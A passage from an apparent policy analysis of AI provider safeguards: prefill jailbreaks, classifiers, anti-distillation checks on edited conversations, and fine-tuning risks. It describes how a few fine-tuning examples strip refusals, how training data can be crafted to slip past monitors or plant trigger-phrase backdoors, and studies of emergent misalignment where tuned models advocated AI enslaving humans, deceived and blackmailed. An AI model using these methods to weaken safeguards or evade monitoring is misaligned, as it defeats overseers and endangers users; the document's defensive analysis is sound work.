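Developers who had used prefill by accident, without needing it, got back everything they lost. Adding a blank message makes their agents work again. It doesn't reopen the more powerful attack, because the model then starts a new reply.

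### Could better training have made prefill safe?

Instead of removing prefill, a provider can train its models to resist it. The model has to learn to recover from a bad start, for instance by stopping partway through a dangerous answer and refusing to continue. This is difficult because a language model mainly learns to continue text consistently. Anthropic said that in one successful attack on Opus 4, the model gave harmful advice to stay consistent with the words already attributed to it.

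Research on such training has made real progress without solving the problem. One method from 2026 cut the average success rate of attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but one of the models still gave way more than 80% of the time. An average of 21.7% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 21.7% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 71% of the time:

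$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^5 \approx 0.71$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time, so the true figure for five attempts is probably lower. But if a provider relied on this kind of training alone, anyone willing to keep trying would have a fairly good chance of success.

Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. Its fixes for Opus 4 greatly reduced a serious weakness but left the model slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors. Removing prefill cuts the success rate of partial prefill attacks to zero on the models it covers, as long as the API enforces the removal everywhere the provider sells access.

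Training may also make prefill less useful to honest developers. A model trained to break off replies that have harmful openings might also abandon a villain's speech halfway through, or interrupt a translation of a violent novel to object to it. It is unclear how often this would happen, but it would depend on how well the training distinguished harmful openings from merely unpleasant ones.

Even if they remove prefill, providers still need to train models to recover from a bad opening to a reply. Anthropic still lets developers include invented replies earlier in the conversation, and a model that recovers well from a bad opening should also cope better with a bad conversation history. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can still prefill its replies.

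### Could classifiers catch the attacks instead?

A provider can also check requests with a classifier, a separate model that looks for misuse. A prefill is part of the request, so the classifier can check it before the main model writes anything. The classifier can also check the reply as it is being written and stop it partway. Neither check relies on the main model refusing. Anthropic argued that prefill attacks didn't undermine the most important protections for Opus 4 because those included safeguards outside the model.

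Anthropic has since gone much further with this approach. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of advanced AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic either refuses a flagged request or sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user about the switch.

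These classifiers make mistakes that affect people who have never heard of prefill. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterward, so Anthropic was evidently adjusting the system. By late September, Anthropic was measuring few false alarms in three categories, which included biology but not cybersecurity, and had resumed charging customers for refusals in those three.

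Classifiers also cover only certain subjects. They make sense for blocking help with biological weapons, where a provider can justify turning away some students to stop one attacker. But they are poorly suited to the many lesser harms that prefill could produce, such as a hateful post or a scam script, because a classifier strict enough to catch all of these would block legitimate requests from novelists, journalists and content moderators every day.

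Anthropic could have combined the two approaches by keeping prefill but applying stricter classifiers to requests that used it. Then only the developers who wanted the feature would have faced the extra false alarms. Most of their requests would have been easy to clear, because openings like a brace or "Here is the summary" can't do much harm. It could have accepted a short list of such openings automatically and checked only the rest.

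Screening prefills with a classifier would have preserved the ordinary uses but required some engineering work, and structured outputs and instructions already served most of those uses well enough. Developers who wanted the model to continue arbitrary text lost the most, and their requests would have been the hardest to check, because a classifier would have to judge 3,000 words of a half-finished thriller by what the model might write next. Realistically, screening would have left those developers with a feature that worked most of the time and failed unpredictably, which is still better than nothing for someone resuming a translation. Anthropic would also have had to build it for models that were about to start reasoning before nearly every reply, and prefill had never worked on those models.

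## How did Anthropic restrict edits to past conversations?

Anthropic no longer lets many API customers edit the earlier part of a conversation and still use Claude's reasoning from later in it. The rule began with accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, and covers every account on the newest models. Customers can still edit the text, but Claude must then continue without that reasoning. Most honest developers can adapt with moderate effort. Anthropic reports a very large fall in distillation, but it introduced several defenses around the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this one contributed.

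### Why developers rewrite earlier turns

Programs resend the whole conversation with every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also resends every tool result, as Anthropic explains to its users. After a few hours of work, this history is expensive to send and may approach the limit of what the model can read at once. Developers deal with this through compaction, which usually means replacing old turns with a summary.

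Some programs also insert reminders. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, gives the example of a reminder that the user can't see a tool's output. The model needs this reminder for only one turn, so programs would add it to the history and delete it from the next request.

Other programs change the available tools partway through a conversation. A travel-booking agent might get a payment tool only after the customer has chosen a flight, so that it can't charge a card too early. The list of tools comes before all the messages, so adding a tool changes the beginning of the conversation.

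These edits cost extra even before Anthropic restricted them. The API keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of text it has recently processed, and rereading that text is cheap if it hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, but $0.25 per million for tokens read from the cache. At those prices, a 200,000-token history costs $0.05 to reread and $2 to process again after an edit near the start. Many developers had therefore already learned to add to a conversation rather than rewrite it.

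### What the API checks

Anthropic restricted these edits because distillers use them to extract Claude's reasoning, which the API returns only in encrypted thinking blocks. Anthropic calls the new rule "preserved thinking".

Under this rule, Anthropic ties each thinking block to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools and all the earlier messages. When a program sends the conversation back, the API checks whether any of that material has changed. If it has, the API normally rejects the whole request with an error; otherwise, Claude can use the block. An edit near the beginning affects every later block, because they are all tied to the edited passage.

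A developer can choose a setting that drops the affected blocks instead. The request then succeeds, Claude answers from the visible text alone, and the response lists the blocks that the API removed.

Each block is also tied to the model that created it, and only some other models can read it. Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, for example. The API leaves them out without returning an error, and Claude can use them again if the conversation goes back to Fable 5.1. On some recent models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban. It also protects private information in the reasoning if someone leaks the conversation.

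Distillers can't use the setting that drops blocks to get around the rule, because it removes the reasoning they want. Browser makers put a similar condition on the use of SharedArrayBuffer. A malicious site could meet it only by giving up access to the data it wanted to steal. Like the browser makers, Anthropic can let customers edit without first deciding which of them are honest.

However, preserved thinking protects only the reasoning. If a history has no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to check, so people can still insert invented replies to try to get harmful output.

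### An agent that shortens its history

Suppose an agent has spent 60 turns looking for a bug in a shop's checkout software. The program running the agent replaces the first 50 turns with a one-page summary and keeps the last 10 word for word, because they contain the code the agent is working on.

Before the change, Claude would read the summary, the last ten turns and its own reasoning from those turns. It might have concluded in turn 54 that the payment code was fine and the fault was in the tax calculation. It could continue from that conclusion even if it had never mentioned it in a reply.

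Under preserved thinking, the blocks from turns 51 to 60 no longer match the conversation before them, because Claude wrote them after 50 full turns that a summary has since replaced. The result depends on what the program sends with the next message.

| What the program sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The summary and the last ten turns, with their thinking blocks | Error |
| The same, with the setting that drops blocks | Claude reads the ten turns without its reasoning |
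| A summary of all 60 turns and nothing else from the history | No error, but Claude loses the exact wording of recent turns |
| The full history, with Anthropic's own compaction turned on | Anthropic's API summarizes older turns and keeps recent ones word for word |

If the developer drops the blocks, Claude may re-examine the payment code. New thinking blocks are then tied to the shortened history, so Claude can keep using them unless the program edits that history again.

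### New accounts first

On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to accounts created on or after August 31. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation.

That is plausible, since distillers use large numbers of fraudulent accounts and have to open more when Anthropic closes them. It also spared established customers, who were the most likely to have programs that depended on editing. They could keep running those programs on the older models and adapt them before moving to Fable 5.2, which probably reduced complaints.

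A cutoff date makes older accounts more valuable to distillers. Someone who had opened accounts in July, or bought such accounts from their owners, could continue as before on Fable 5.1. Anthropic closed this gap for Fable 5.2, its newest model, by applying the rule to every account, but the gap remained for earlier models.

Anthropic also didn't run the conversation check on Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to approved customers. It may have thought vetting customers made the check unnecessary, but it runs the check for all accounts on Mythos 5.2.

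Phasing in the restriction by account can confuse developers who sell software to other businesses. An agent might work in tests on the developer's old account, then fail for a customer who opened an account last week. For OpenRouter users, whether they get the error also depends on which cloud provider handles the request. OpenRouter advises them not to rely on edits succeeding, even where they currently do.

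### What developers got in return

Anthropic supplied a replacement for each common kind of edit. Its compaction feature can prepare a summary while the agent keeps working. For changes to instructions, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* tells developers to add a new system message where the change should take effect. Developers can give the travel agent its payment tool in a similar way, without changing the original tool list.

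OpenRouter describes a message for one-turn reminders that Claude stops seeing after the next turn. The program keeps sending the message, so the history stays the same, but the developer no longer pays for it. This is better than inserting and deleting a reminder because it also preserves the cache.

These replacements do most of what developers needed, but several are still in beta, and developers have to check whether each is available on their cloud service. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, handle thinking blocks automatically. Makers of competing agents had to do that work themselves or rely more on Anthropic's features.

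Anthropic acknowledges that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, presumably because Claude has to repeat its reasoning. This is expensive because output on Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as ordinary input. Anthropic recommends the setting only as a stopgap.

A bug in Claude Code showed how badly an agent can work without its earlier reasoning. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle, but it kept doing so on every later turn. Anthropic traced users' reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices to the bug. A developer who edits the history on every turn could have much the same problem, while one who drops blocks after a single compaction should see milder effects, since Claude can keep the reasoning it writes afterward.

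No replacement fully solves the problem of removing private information. Anthropic says a company that deletes a password from a customer's chat must also delete every thinking block after the password first appeared. That would be wise even without the new check, because Claude may have repeated the password in its reasoning, where the company can't see it. But if the password appeared in the second message of a long task, Claude loses nearly all its earlier reasoning.

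### Has distillation fallen?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its new methods reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers extracted. So the figure is about Claude's reasoning, and it doesn't show whether distillers also collected fewer of its ordinary answers.

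Preserved thinking was only one of these methods. As 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic also used classifiers to block attempts to extract reasoning, and set stricter limits for accounts that kept trying. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. Any of these measures could account for much of the fall. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand, whereas the conversation check stops every edited request that still contains affected blocks, even if the edit was innocent. It would therefore help to know how much protection the check adds to the classifiers.

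OpenAI has a similar rule. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when a developer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. The evidence has a similar gap, though, because OpenAI was also using other defenses, including classifiers that look for leaked reasoning in the model's tool calls, so the tests don't show how much this rule helped.

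OpenAI's choice keeps more programs running, because edited requests work without developers having to change a setting. Anthropic's error is more disruptive, but it makes the problem hard to miss. If an agent lost its reasoning without an error, its developer might spend days looking for the cause of its poor work.

A low success rate in a company's own tests may also not last. Libon and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that researchers had tested only against fixed methods. They want claims about distillation defenses to specify how many requests an attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and which API features are available. Without these details, companies and regulators may rely on protection that fails against a more capable attacker, they warn.

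Anthropic could measure the effect of preserved thinking fairly well, because it phased in the rule by account creation date. It could compare how much Fable 5.1 reasoning distillers extracted through accounts created in the last week of August with how much they extracted through accounts created in the first week of September. The classifiers and bans would affect both groups, so a large difference would suggest that the conversation check had caused it. The comparison would be less reliable if distillers knew the date and rushed to open accounts before it. Anthropic would also need to count the honest requests that failed and estimate how much distillation moved to other companies' models.

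Anthropic expects some distillers to switch to models with weaker protection, so it has urged other developers and the companies that host models to build defenses too. OpenAI has also been targeted. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' reasoning. The operation began no later than the first week of July, before Anthropic's new rule, so the rule can't have caused it.

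Even if the full reasoning were completely protected, distillers would still have something useful, because anyone who pays for the API could collect answers and summaries. In an Anthropic experiment that 许 describes, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while a student trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8%.

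### Whom does the rule protect?

Critics of the rule can point out that Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. The main difference is permission, which a company has commercial reasons to refuse its competitors.

Anthropic replies that distilled models lack safeguards, and gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that it says distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise treats protecting exact reasoning as a cybersecurity issue. In its experiment on coding and defensive security work, according to O'Shei, student models did better when trained on exact reasoning than on summaries.

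That experiment strengthens the case for protecting reasoning in particular, since security skills can help attackers as well as defenders. It doesn't show how much harm a distilled model would cause.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, instead describes distillation as part of a Chinese effort to overcome US limits on exports of advanced chips. This concern is about which country has the most capable AI, so it would remain even if every distilled model had excellent safeguards. People who don't share it have less reason to accept the inconvenience.

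Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. This shows that the company was willing to lose money to prevent distillation, but not that its motive was mainly safety, because a business can sensibly refuse a customer who is using its product to build a cheaper rival.

The rule's design doesn't establish Anthropic's motive either. It fits the stated purpose closely, because developers lose only the use of reasoning that follows an edit, but it would protect both Anthropic's business and the public. It also makes no exception for a company that would copy the reasoning and keep the safeguards, although such an exception would be hard to create without trusting the company's promise to keep them.

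Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has argued that stopping distillation is ultimately a technical problem. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for warning signs such as customers scoring a model's responses or generating large amounts of synthetic data. Honest developers do both when they test their products, so a provider that relies on monitoring alone will sometimes suspect the wrong people. A check on edited histories avoids that mistake because it applies equally to all customers.

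O'Shei objects more broadly to hiding reasoning. He argues that customers pay for it and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong before it does something destructive. This is a serious objection to encrypting the reasoning but a weaker one to preserved thinking, because Claude's full reasoning was already encrypted before Anthropic restricted edits, and developers can still ask for a readable summary.

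### The end of forced tool use

Developers moving to Fable 5.1 also lost the ability to force a tool call, as they did on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The setting had let them require Claude to call a particular tool, or at least one of the available tools. For example, a program that stores meeting notes could require Claude to put its summary into a "record summary" tool instead of replying in text.

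The API now rejects such requests. Anthropic recommends telling Claude which tool to use and turning on a strict mode that makes any call follow the developer's schema. Strict mode doesn't guarantee that Claude will make a call, so developers have to handle occasional replies that don't call a tool. Some customers who manage their own encryption keys can't use strict mode on Fable models and have to rely on the instruction alone.

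Anthropic's migration guide doesn't cite misuse as a reason for this change, and there is a good technical reason for it. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that forced tool calls were incompatible with extended thinking, but Fable 5 accepted them even though its thinking was always on. OpenRouter explains that forcing a call made such models skip their thinking and do the work in the values they sent to the tool. Letting Claude think first should produce better calls.

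Anthropic may also have wanted to protect Claude's reasoning. Developers can read the values in a tool call, so any reasoning Claude writes there is unencrypted, and OpenAI checks its models' tool calls for this kind of leak. But the technical problem is older than Anthropic's campaign against distillation and is enough to explain the decision. Anthropic also didn't give existing accounts the extra time on Fable 5.1 that they got with preserved thinking. Even long-standing customers with no connection to distillation therefore had to replace forced calls before moving their programs to the new model.

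## Should providers withdraw fine-tuning, or screen it?

Screening is better than withdrawal for most fine-tuning, as long as the provider also tests each finished model and monitors its use. Checking the training data alone isn't enough, and 2026 research makes it look even weaker. OpenAI is nevertheless ending fine-tuning and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. It told customers this was because fewer of them needed the feature, and didn't cite misuse. The decision therefore helps show what customers lose when a provider winds down a feature, but it isn't evidence that screening failed.

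### What customers gain

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the feature for sorting text into categories, nuanced translation, output in a particular format, and instructions that a model keeps failing to follow. A customer can start with ten examples, and OpenAI usually sees improvement with 50 to 100.

A fine-tuned model has already learned from the customer's examples, so the customer doesn't have to include them in every request. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% with fine-tuning. Early users also kept their prompts short without losing performance, according to CIO Dive. Customers pay by the token, so shorter prompts make each request cheaper.

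Training is cheap. In 2024 OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o, so one pass through the insurer's ten thousand sorted claims would have cost $125 at 500 tokens per claim. Collecting the claims and checking the results would have cost far more.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more accurate at a narrow task. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a tuned model from Cosine scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. That was a record at the time. A tuned model from Distyl came first on a test of turning questions into database queries, with 71.83%. OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the feature and gave no score for either system without fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

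### Why a few examples can weaken safeguards

In supervised fine-tuning, the default method at OpenAI, the customer supplies prompts together with the replies they want. The training program measures how probable the model finds each of those replies, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make them more probable. It is trying to reduce a number called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

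Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token. The sum adds the logprobs of the reply's tokens, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the model assigns the reply a high probability.

This loss depends only on the customer's examples. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that produce the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and no term in the loss preserves that tendency. A prefill has to overcome it in every new request, but fine-tuning can weaken it once for all later requests.

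Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples could override many of the safeguards in the two models they tested. The training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's API. The tuned models also became more willing to help with bombs and malware, which the examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that they had removed a general safeguard rather than taught the models anything new. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) summarizes their results.

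Customers can cause the same kind of damage by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al.) found that safety weakened somewhat even after training on ordinary data. A business that only wanted a friendlier tone could end up with a model that refuses harmful requests less often, and might never notice.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it most strongly in GPT-4o and an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

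The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misaligned models, but the effect was more brittle than earlier work had implied and very sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost immediately, but a difference in the length of the replies explained most of this. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

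This brittleness means accidents may be rarer than the first experiments suggested. But if something as trivial as reply length can change the outcome, nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior by reading its training data, and providers shouldn't count on a few good examples to repair the damage.

### The controls and their gaps

A provider that keeps fine-tuning can check the training data, the finished model, how the model is used, or the customer. It can also limit which models customers may train.

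| Control | What it misses | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Examples that look harmless but have harmful effects | Time and money when the screen blocks good data |
| Testing the tuned model | Behavior the tests don't cover, or that only certain prompts bring out | The same, when a good model fails |
| Monitoring use | Harm from the first few replies, and harm that looks like ordinary work | Some privacy |
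| Vetting customers | Accidents, and bad data that an honest customer got from someone else | Access, if they are small or unknown |
| Offering only weaker models | Harms that need little ability, such as hateful posts | The accuracy of the best models |

#### Screening the data

When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened training data with its ordinary moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its cloud service, stops a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity.

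These checks should catch openly harmful examples like the ten that Qi and colleagues used, but they do much less against examples that look innocent. Qi and colleagues had already written some that moderation tools didn't flag. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen more systematically. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, asked a Claude model for training data that could get past a monitor much like the company's own and still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

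The experiment deliberately favored the attacker by letting Claude practice against the monitor. Real customers usually can't do this, but providers do give them some feedback. Microsoft tells customers which categories of harm it found in rejected data and doesn't charge for the failed job. This is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also lets attackers practice for free. A provider could limit this by counting how often each account's data is rejected.

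A more basic problem is that the effect of a training example can depend on the examples around it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one harmless demonstration, they trained a small open-weight model on 5,000 examples that contained no German, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 examples alone did not have this effect.

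The same pattern appeared with harmful behavior, though the effect was smaller. A set of examples that barely changed a model by itself raised its rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when combined with ordinary examples. The rate rose only under one particular set of instructions and didn't change under normal ones.

A provider can't detect such an effect by screening examples one at a time or by testing a suspicious batch separately from the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and didn't try to get anything past a commercial provider, so the practical danger is uncertain. It may be greatest for honest customers who buy data from contractors or collect it from the web, because someone else could plant the examples.

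Screening is hard even when nobody is trying to evade it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the sources of some unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. They found small sets of prompts connected with these two traits. Removing those prompts from the training data didn't remove the traits, but having a different model write the replies did. They don't know which examples were responsible. If Google's researchers can't find the cause in their own data, an automatic check on a customer's file is unlikely to do better.

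The screens also stop good data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer insisted that a rejected file was clean and complained that OpenAI had never explained what triggers a rejection. Another had spent time and money on a dataset and objected when OpenAI blocked it a month later.

#### Testing the finished model

A provider can test a model after tuning it rather than guess from the data how it will behave. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft also tests tuned models before customers can use them.

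This catches accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks, if the damage falls into one of the categories. None of OpenAI's 13 categories specifically covers deceiving the user or writing insecure code, so a model like the ones Betley and colleagues trained might partly pass.

A large enough test will usually catch rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in one reply out of a hundred, a test with 100 prompts has about a 37% chance of missing it ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and a test with 500 prompts has less than a 1% chance. But more prompts don't help if the model misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase that the test doesn't include. The model that spoke German in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know the name.

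Providers could reduce this gap by basing some test prompts on the customer's training data, which they already have. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work by Dubiński and others in which models seemed well behaved in general but misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data. Tailored tests would cost more than a standard set, and a planted phrase could still be hard to find among thousands of ordinary ones.

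OpenAI's tests have also been inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model failed even though an earlier one trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. The model was being trained to plan data analysis, a task that poses little danger. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

#### Monitoring, vetting and weaker models

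OpenAI also said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Unlike the earlier checks, monitoring can catch a harmful model even if nobody understands how the training made it harmful. Providers can monitor use because the tuned model stays on their servers.

For the most dangerous subjects, the provider can also put a separate classifier between the tuned model and its users, as Anthropic does with its most capable models. The customer's training changes the model but not the classifier, so fine-tuning on ten examples for $0.20 can't disable it. Classifiers will still miss some harmful replies, especially those that look like ordinary work, such as a scam letter that reads like marketing or insecure code, which usually looks like any other code.

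Vetting customers works against people who intend harm and can't pass as a legitimate business. It doesn't prevent a respectable hospital from accidentally weakening its model's safeguards through fine-tuning, so a provider that vets its customers should still test the models they fine-tune.

Offering only weaker models for fine-tuning limits the harm a tuned copy can do. OpenAI's guide lists three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and none of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI doesn't say whether safety was the reason. The limit does little to stop an attacker if better open-weight models are available, but it prevents customers from fine-tuning the provider's current models.

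### When should a provider withdraw it?

The best argument for withdrawal is that an attacker can try many datasets and needs only one to work. The provider has to anticipate every dataset that would work, and the research on screening suggests it can't. Ending fine-tuning would prevent both these attacks and the accidents.

But a tuned model that gets past screening adds to the harm only if monitoring misses its harmful output and that output is worse than what the attacker could get elsewhere. People can train open-weight models on any data, with nobody screening the data, testing the result or watching its use. Withdrawing fine-tuning from an old, modest model therefore prevents little serious harm, and it takes cheap, accurate sorting away from thousands of businesses.

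The balance is different for a provider's most capable models, particularly in subjects such as biological weapons, where one reply could contribute to serious harm. Before offering to fine-tune such a model, a provider should show that its classifiers still work on tuned copies, including copies trained by people trying to evade them. If it can't, it should offer fine-tuning only on older models.

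### How OpenAI is ending fine-tuning

OpenAI announced the end of its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. By its own earlier count, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API. It closed the feature to customers in stages and is retiring the underlying models at about the same time.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New training jobs for organizations that had never used fine-tuning |
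| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for everyone |
| January 14, 2027 | Tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reason for the shutdown. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

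The order of the closures fits this explanation. OpenAI first turned away organizations that had never used the feature, then those that had stopped using it. A company worried mainly about attacks is unlikely to have let its active customers, including any attackers among them, keep training models for another eight months. OpenAI may also have been glad to drop the safety work, but there is no sign that misuse drove the decision. OpenAI also published nothing about how often its checks had failed, so other providers can't use its withdrawal to judge whether screening works.

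Providers can learn from OpenAI's transition. In May, OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep running until it retired the models they were based on. It had not yet set a retirement date for the main GPT-4.1 model, and one developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' notice. On October 14, OpenAI gave three months' notice, half the minimum in its own policy. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice and that customers will have no OpenAI model left to retrain on.

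The last two dates in the timetable make little sense together, because a customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on January 5 can use it for only nine days. So for most practical purposes, OpenAI ended fine-tuning in October, when it announced the retirement of the last suitable models.

OpenAI's wording also confused people. It said it would switch off tuned models when it "deprecated" their base models, but it defines deprecation as the announcement of a retirement, not the shutdown. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the same page still carried a sentence from 2023 assuring customers that an earlier retirement wouldn't affect tuned models. Customers could easily have taken that sentence for current policy.

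### Can prompting replace it?

Some specialists agreed with OpenAI. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote in a post quoted by Sawers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, said that a few companies with specialist teams now train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

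Both men's companies work on the alternatives, but their view is plausible for many uses. Developers who once trained GPT-3.5 to return valid JSON no longer need to, and OpenAI's new Decisions API does some of the sorting that businesses used to train models to do.

Other developers had already tried prompting and found it inadequate. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one described using a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters because neither prompting nor looking up reference material for each reply gave them a consistent personality. Another had trained a model for accuracy in a particular profession and didn't know what to do next. A third, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and thought the change weakened the main appeal of its services. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and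 platform*, a developer asked whether money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted if OpenAI retired that model.

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises the longer-term concern that AI companies increasingly train their models to work with their own harnesses and for a handful of popular uses, which can make the models less adaptable to anyone else's software. Fine-tuning let customers correct for this. Without it, a developer whose product works differently has to try to override the model's trained behavior through prompting.

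Whether prompting costs less depends on the task. OpenAI recommends replacing all four models retiring in January with GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper per token than any of them. But Luna reasons before it answers unless the developer switches this off, and Digital Matters warns that the reasoning can raise costs and slow replies. A long prompt full of examples also adds to the cost of every request. The insurer would have to run the same few hundred claims through both systems and compare the errors and the bills. OpenAI could have published such comparisons for common tasks, which would have been more persuasive than just saying its new models are better.

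### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI's customers can still fine-tune models from other providers. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini to business customers, and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock cloud service. In managed fine-tuning, the provider runs the training and keeps the tuned model on its own servers, so it can screen the data and monitor use. But the customer can use the tuned model only as long as the provider keeps the base model.

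Microsoft is the closest substitute, because it sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models and accepts code written for OpenAI's API. Microsoft planned to run tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after it stops training new ones. But new GPT-4o customers had to start by March 31, 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI announced its withdrawal. Anyone who first looked for an alternative in May would have had to retrain on GPT-4.1.

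Customers can avoid such deadlines by using an open-weight model. They can fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones and so takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model. They can keep the result for as long as they like and run it on their own computers or a rented server. But they have to maintain it, and they lose the safety tests that a managed service would have run. Losing those tests matters most to customers with no bad intentions, who may not think to check whether training on their claims or translations has also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

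No one has published counts of how many customers chose each of these routes or went back to prompting. In the forum thread about existing projects, one developer asked another whether they had found an alternative, and got no answer.

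## Who still needs raw completion, and should researchers keep features the public loses?

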